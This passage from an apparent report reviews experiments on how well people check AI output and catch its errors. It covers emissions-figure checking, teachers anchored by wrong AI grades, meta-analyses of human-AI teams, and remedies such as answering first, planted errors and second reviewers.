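Only the proposal experiment can produce a detection rate and a false override rate, and both depend on the panel's judgment. Experts often disagree about start-ups, and an unconventional idea that four of them dislike may turn out to be the best of the year. Following all 48 start-ups for five years would provide a more meaningful standard, but selected start-ups receive support that could affect their results.

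Of the three studies, the Kenyan trial has the most realistic outcome but gives the least evidence about checking, because a weaker owner's losses could come from accepting bad advice, rejecting good advice or carrying out good advice badly. It is still the best guide of the three for someone deciding whether to offer owners the assistant, because it measures the combined result of the advice and what the owners did with it.

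### Boards and senior managers

A survey of how many directors use AI reveals little about how far it influences them. Suppose that nine of a company's 12 directors ask an AI about a planned takeover, and the same eight directors support it before and after. A survey would record 75% use, although the AI changed nobody's vote. At another company, no director uses AI, but the chief executive used it to write the paper that the board relied on, including its list of alternatives. The survey would record no use, although the AI could have determined which options the board considered.

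Even the directors' accounts of AI's influence may be unreliable, because an AI's figure can shift people's estimates even if they reject it. Experiments are better evidence, but only the Nvidia experiment, of these three, tested executives. They made a forecast as an exercise, with none of their company's money at stake.

*EuroExec* (2026), published in August, tested leading language models on the kinds of decisions European executives face and found that the models fell short of expert judgment. This is evidence about the quality of AI advice rather than how far executives check it, because a board could ignore poor advice and lose nothing, or follow excellent advice without reading it or exercising any judgment.

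*EuroExec* also contains a warning for executives who ask one AI to assess another's proposals. A language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, scored the same answers as human evaluators. Although its scores correlated better with the humans' scores than the humans' scores did with each other, it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and its scores did not reflect the variety of the human opinions.

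An AI's scores can correlate strongly with people's scores and still be much more spread out, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If people give three expansion plans 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and an AI gives them 4, 7 and 10, the correlation is perfect. A board would probably discuss all three plans if it saw the people's scores, and might ask why one evaluator preferred the plan in last place, but if it saw only the AI's scores, it could reasonably think that no more discussion was needed.

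A company could measure an AI's influence on its board without withholding advice from anyone. Before a strategy meeting, each director would privately record a preferred option, a level of confidence and the main reason for the choice, then read the AI's analysis and record all three again. Over 20 decisions, a board of 12 would produce 240 pairs of answers, which would show how often directors moved towards the AI's recommendation and whether their opinions became more alike. Some directors might change their minds after further thought even without the AI, so for each decision the company could randomly choose half of them to receive the analysis only after they had answered twice.

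## Experiments on what makes reviewers catch AI errors

To look for methods that make company directors better at catching an AI's mistakes, researchers can give people AI output with known errors and vary how they review it. A company would need these methods even if it already knew how often its directors followed the AI.

### Checking figures from emissions reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, the labelling experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. For example, one screen gave a company's Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions, such as those from business travel) for 2020 as 533 tonnes. To check this, the participant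 had to find the Scope 3 figure for that year in the table.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves rather than using an AI, imitating mistakes that language models had made on this kind of task. The participants came from the online platform Prolific and took a short tutorial on the rules for counting emissions, which also appeared on every screen.

The researchers varied three conditions independently, which gave eight groups.

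| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions | All correct | All wrong |
| After marking a figure as incorrect | Nothing more to do | Type the correct figure |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | £0.75 for the top 10% |

*Bias in the Loop* measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Its 2025 preprint reports that participants judged about two-thirds of these suggestions correctly, though their success depended heavily on the type of error.

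| Suggested figure | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a misspelled number | 82% |
| Wrong, copied from another year or scope | 77% |
| Wrong under the counting rules | 31% |
| Right, but only under a rule few people knew | 21% |

The last row concerns a table in which the phone maker BlackBerry reported its emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Nearly four in five participants rejected a correct figure because they didn't know which of the two counted.

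If the four errors were one wrong year, one wrong scope, one misspelling and one broken rule, these results imply a detection rate of about 67% and a false override rate of about 33%. By the break-even formula for review, reviewers with those rates reduce errors only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. Excluding the BlackBerry table lowers the false override rate to roughly 10% and the break-even point to about 12%. An accountant who specialises in emissions would presumably do better on both difficult tables.

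Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so a manager could not have told from the timestamps which figures participants had found difficult.

### Extra effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one from the AI. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

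Extra effort therefore made people more reluctant to overrule the AI without making them less accurate overall. Whether that is good depends on how often the AI errs. If the requirement lowered both the detection rate and the false override rate by two percentage points, reviewers checking 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, would miss one more error and wrongly override 19 fewer correct figures. An office that considers a missed error far more serious than a false override might still want to remove the extra step. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another supply the corrections.

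The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small: a participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. The researchers also suspect that people were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task. A larger payment might have made them more attentive, but it would not have given them knowledge they lacked, such as how BlackBerry counts its electricity.

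Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical half of this group caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. The study did not randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that helped them.

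The experiment also favoured suspicion because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. For example, suppose a sceptic catches five percentage points more errors than an enthusiast but wrongly rejects three points more correct figures. The sceptic would make about 16 fewer mistakes per 1,000 figures if four in every seven were wrong, but about 26 more if the AI erred 5% of the time. Recruiting sceptics as reviewers could therefore increase total mistakes when the AI is reliable.

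### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to grade a student's exercise in their own subject. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

The researchers randomised whether the grade was attributed to a colleague or an AI system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient, which they varied by changing the student's answers. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a student with four correct answers deserved 8 and a student with one correct answer deserved 2.

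| Error in the suggested grade | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers removed about half of the three-point error from harsh grades, but only 36% to 40% from lenient ones. Harsh grades with the AI label stayed further from the fair grade than those with the human label. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location, the researchers estimated this difference at 0.30 points, or 22% more remaining error. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

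All the participants were teachers, and the checklist had done the difficult part of the marking, but this did not prevent the mistake. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show whether teachers did better than other people would have. Among the teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of experience. The effect was clearest among those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups were uncertain. These results are about the label's effect, so they don't show that younger teachers were worse graders.

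The teachers rated the AI below the human colleague on ability and fairness, yet they left more of its harsh error in place. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This experiment compared responses to two labels, while the emissions experiment compared people with different attitudes, so their seemingly conflicting results may be compatible.

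The researchers' explanation is that strictness made the AI seem competent. That is plausible, but their evidence is confusing. In their analysis, much of the effect comes from the AI label raising teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the AI was harsh. The researchers also collected these ratings after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some teachers may have been justifying their choice.

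### Whether people and AI do better together

Catching more errors is worthwhile only if the reviewed work ends up better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), equivalent to 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

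When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone scored 55%, and people with the AI's help scored 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

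These findings are now partly out of date, because most of the systems were not generative AI. The average loss was not settled even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team has since published a version that AI agents keep up to date, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance by itself, so most of these experiments cannot show whether the person added anything. Comparing the pair with the better of the two is also a demanding standard, since an employer often doesn't know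 beforehand which will do better.

People working with AI can also fail by relying on it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Making these radiologists more suspicious of AI would have done harm.

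### Six remedies and who has tried them

The evidence for the usual remedies is uneven, and few researchers have compared them on professionals.

| Remedy | How it should help | Main cost | Participants so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's output | Prevents anchoring | Doing some of the work twice | Direct comparison in simulated cases; pathologists and bankers without such a comparison |
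| Explanations that are cheap to verify | Reduces the effort of checking | Building reliable links to evidence | Mixed groups, including doctors, students and online workers |
| Planted errors | Keeps reviewers alert and reveals what they miss | Creating and removing the errors | Online participants, without feedback |
| Reviewing a selection | Leaves more time for each case | Unreviewed errors get through | Online participants; some professional use |
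| Second independent reviewer | Catches what the first one misses | Twice the labour | Professional use, without a controlled comparison |
| Personal accountability | Makes careless approval costly | Defensive decisions | Professionals, but mainly in court records |

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

Prison staff in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. They see its assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper's two experiments simulated this kind of decision and varied whether the AI's support came before or after the participant's own judgment. Wrong support reduced participants' accuracy more when it came before their judgment.

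Studies of professionals show that anchoring occurs, but they don't show whether answering first reduces it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate after bad advice, and the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. This influence was stronger under time pressure and weaker among more experienced experts.

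Everyone in that study answered alone first, so no group saw the AI's figure from the start. Few experts can have remembered their first estimates after two weeks. A fair trial would randomise whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's figure, and those who answer first would see it minutes later.

Answering before reading the AI's output takes little time when the answer is a number or a yes or no. For a 20-page memo, it could use up most of the time saved by using AI. A lawyer could instead spend five minutes writing down the likely conclusion and the cases that ought to appear, then check how the AI's memo differs. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a short note is enough.

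### Explanations and feedback

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that included explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Persuasive rationales led evaluators of start-up proposals to reject good applications, so the average probably combines explanations that help people check with ones that discourage checking.

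*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and offers a possible reason for the disappointing average. Only ten of the papers gave participants outcome feedback, which is the right answer after each case. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). The first estimate rests on only 24 results, the true effect could be zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback. Still, it is plausible that people need to see where an AI's explanations fail before they can judge the next one.

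Feedback is scarce in much professional work. A lawyer may wait a year for a judgment, and a minister may never learn what a rejected policy would have done. Checking work against a source is often the best substitute for feedback. In the emissions experiment, with the table on the same screen, most participants noticed a figure from the wrong year, but most missed the broken rule, although the rules were on the screen too. A link to a source therefore probably helps more with checking a quotation than with checking an argument.

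### Planted errors

An organisation that plants an error knows the correct answer, so it can measure the detection rate and give the reviewer immediate feedback. Beck and colleagues propose placing planted errors throughout a task to see whether people notice them.

One experiment suggests that planted errors alone don't improve checking. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions did no better afterwards than those who began with three right ones. But nobody told the first group that those suggestions were wrong, so participants who missed the errors had no reason to become more careful. The experiment doesn't show whether planted errors would work with feedback.

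Estimating one validator's detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 85 planted errors if the true rate is 67%. A validator who approves 120 drafts a day, with errors planted in 2% of them, would need about seven working weeks to reach that number. A team could get a collective figure much sooner. The office also needs a dependable way to remove the planted errors, since a fake citation that reached a court would be as embarrassing as a real hallucination.

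### Reviewing fewer outputs more carefully

Suppose an office has 167 hours to review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. It could spend 10 minutes on each draft or 50 minutes on each of only 200 of them. The detection rates below are assumptions.

| Drafts reviewed | Errors among them | Detection rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 200 chosen at random | 10 | 90% | 9 |
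| The 200 that look riskiest | 30 | 90% | 27 |

Checking the riskiest drafts catches the most errors, if the office can identify those drafts. Checking a random sample catches the fewest but gives the best estimate of how often the AI errs. The two methods work well together because a small random sample of the remaining drafts shows whether the risk-based selection is missing many errors.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) studied how to divide cases between automatic decisions and people with AI assistance. In its online fact-checking experiment, participants made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Asking people to review those cases may therefore achieve little, and their time could be better spent on cases where the AI is uncertain. Because the AI can be confident and wrong, an office would still need to check the cases it decided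 alone, using audits like MIT Solve's.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 67% of errors independently, together they catch about 89%. The emissions results show why that is too optimistic. People tended to miss the same difficult error, so a second reviewer would help less where help was most needed. Applying the rates for each type of suggestion separately, and accepting an objection from either reviewer, gives these estimates:

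| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number caught | 82% | 97% |
| Broken rule caught | 31% | 52% |
| All errors caught | 67% | 85% |
| Correct figures wrongly rejected | 33% | 44% |

Two reviewers catch more errors than one but also reject more correct figures. Sending disagreements to a specialist would limit these wrong rejections, but not when both reviewers make the same mistake. In the BlackBerry case, about 62% of pairs would have agreed to reject the correct figure.

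To be independent, the second reviewer must also not see the first reviewer's decision, and preferably not the AI's answer either. Two people who start from the same suggestion may agree because it influenced both of them. After an incident, Judge Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft as a precaution. This may well catch careless errors, but no one has published a comparison of his chambers' detection rate before and after the rule.

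Adding a second reviewer doubles the labour, so it is easiest to justify for a few important outputs. South Africa's AI policy had many more than two readers, but none had the job of opening its sources. Giving a second reviewer a specific task, such as finding every cited article, would have taken less work and been more useful than another general reading.

### Personal accountability

Lawyers are personally responsible for what they sign, yet fabricated citations kept appearing after courts began punishing those who filed them. This shows that the threat of punishment isn't enough when a lawyer believes that the draft is fine or that someone else has checked it. There might still have been many more fabricated citations without that threat.

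Accountability can also make decisions worse. This may have happened with bail judges, who were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain when an election was near. Similarly, if managers punish reviewers only for missing errors, the reviewers may reject anything unusual.

Neither the emissions experiment nor the teacher experiment tested personal accountability. The small bonus offered to online workers is very different from the risk of losing a licence. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou recommends clear accountability and structured checks, and her team is developing a course to help teachers recognise when they are likely to defer wrongly. A trial could require some reviewers to show which sources they opened and others only to sign, then compare how many planted errors each group caught. A record of the check would at least give a careful reviewer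 credit for approving a correct draft.

### When a human reviewer makes AI more acceptable

Human review can make people more willing to use an AI even if it doesn't improve the result. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants to predict other people's performance in a maths test from short profiles. Participants could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and this share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

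The participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, says the participants were students at ETH Zurich in autumn 2021. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust recommendations with large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. The researchers conclude that the human monitors failed as an emergency brake.

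The validators may have missed the large errors without being careless. A prediction can be far off because someone with an ordinary profile did unusually well or badly, and the profile wouldn't show that. A validator who had the person's earlier test results might have caught some of these errors. The experiment is better evidence that letting reviewers change an AI's output can do harm when they have no extra information.

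*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with real customers at a German savings bank. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether borrowers would default on personal loans. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating, and made the final decision on whether to recommend investing. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

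The researchers then offered customers in two branches the chance to invest in ten of the loans. Each customer made a first decision and then received advice, which the researchers randomly attributed to an AI, to a banker working with an AI, or to a banker alone. The last two groups received the same advice. Customers followed it more closely when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Telling customers only about the banker, rather than about both the banker and the AI, made no significant difference.

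A further online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice when a banker was involved, but it found no evidence that they expected the advice to be more accurate. The bankers had not measurably improved the AI's recommendations. People might have felt just as reassured if a banker had approved all the advice without reading it.

The reassurance helped customers here, because those who followed the advice more closely did better financially. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, both from the AI alone and from the bankers working with it. If seven had been wrong, the same trust in the banker would have cost customers money.
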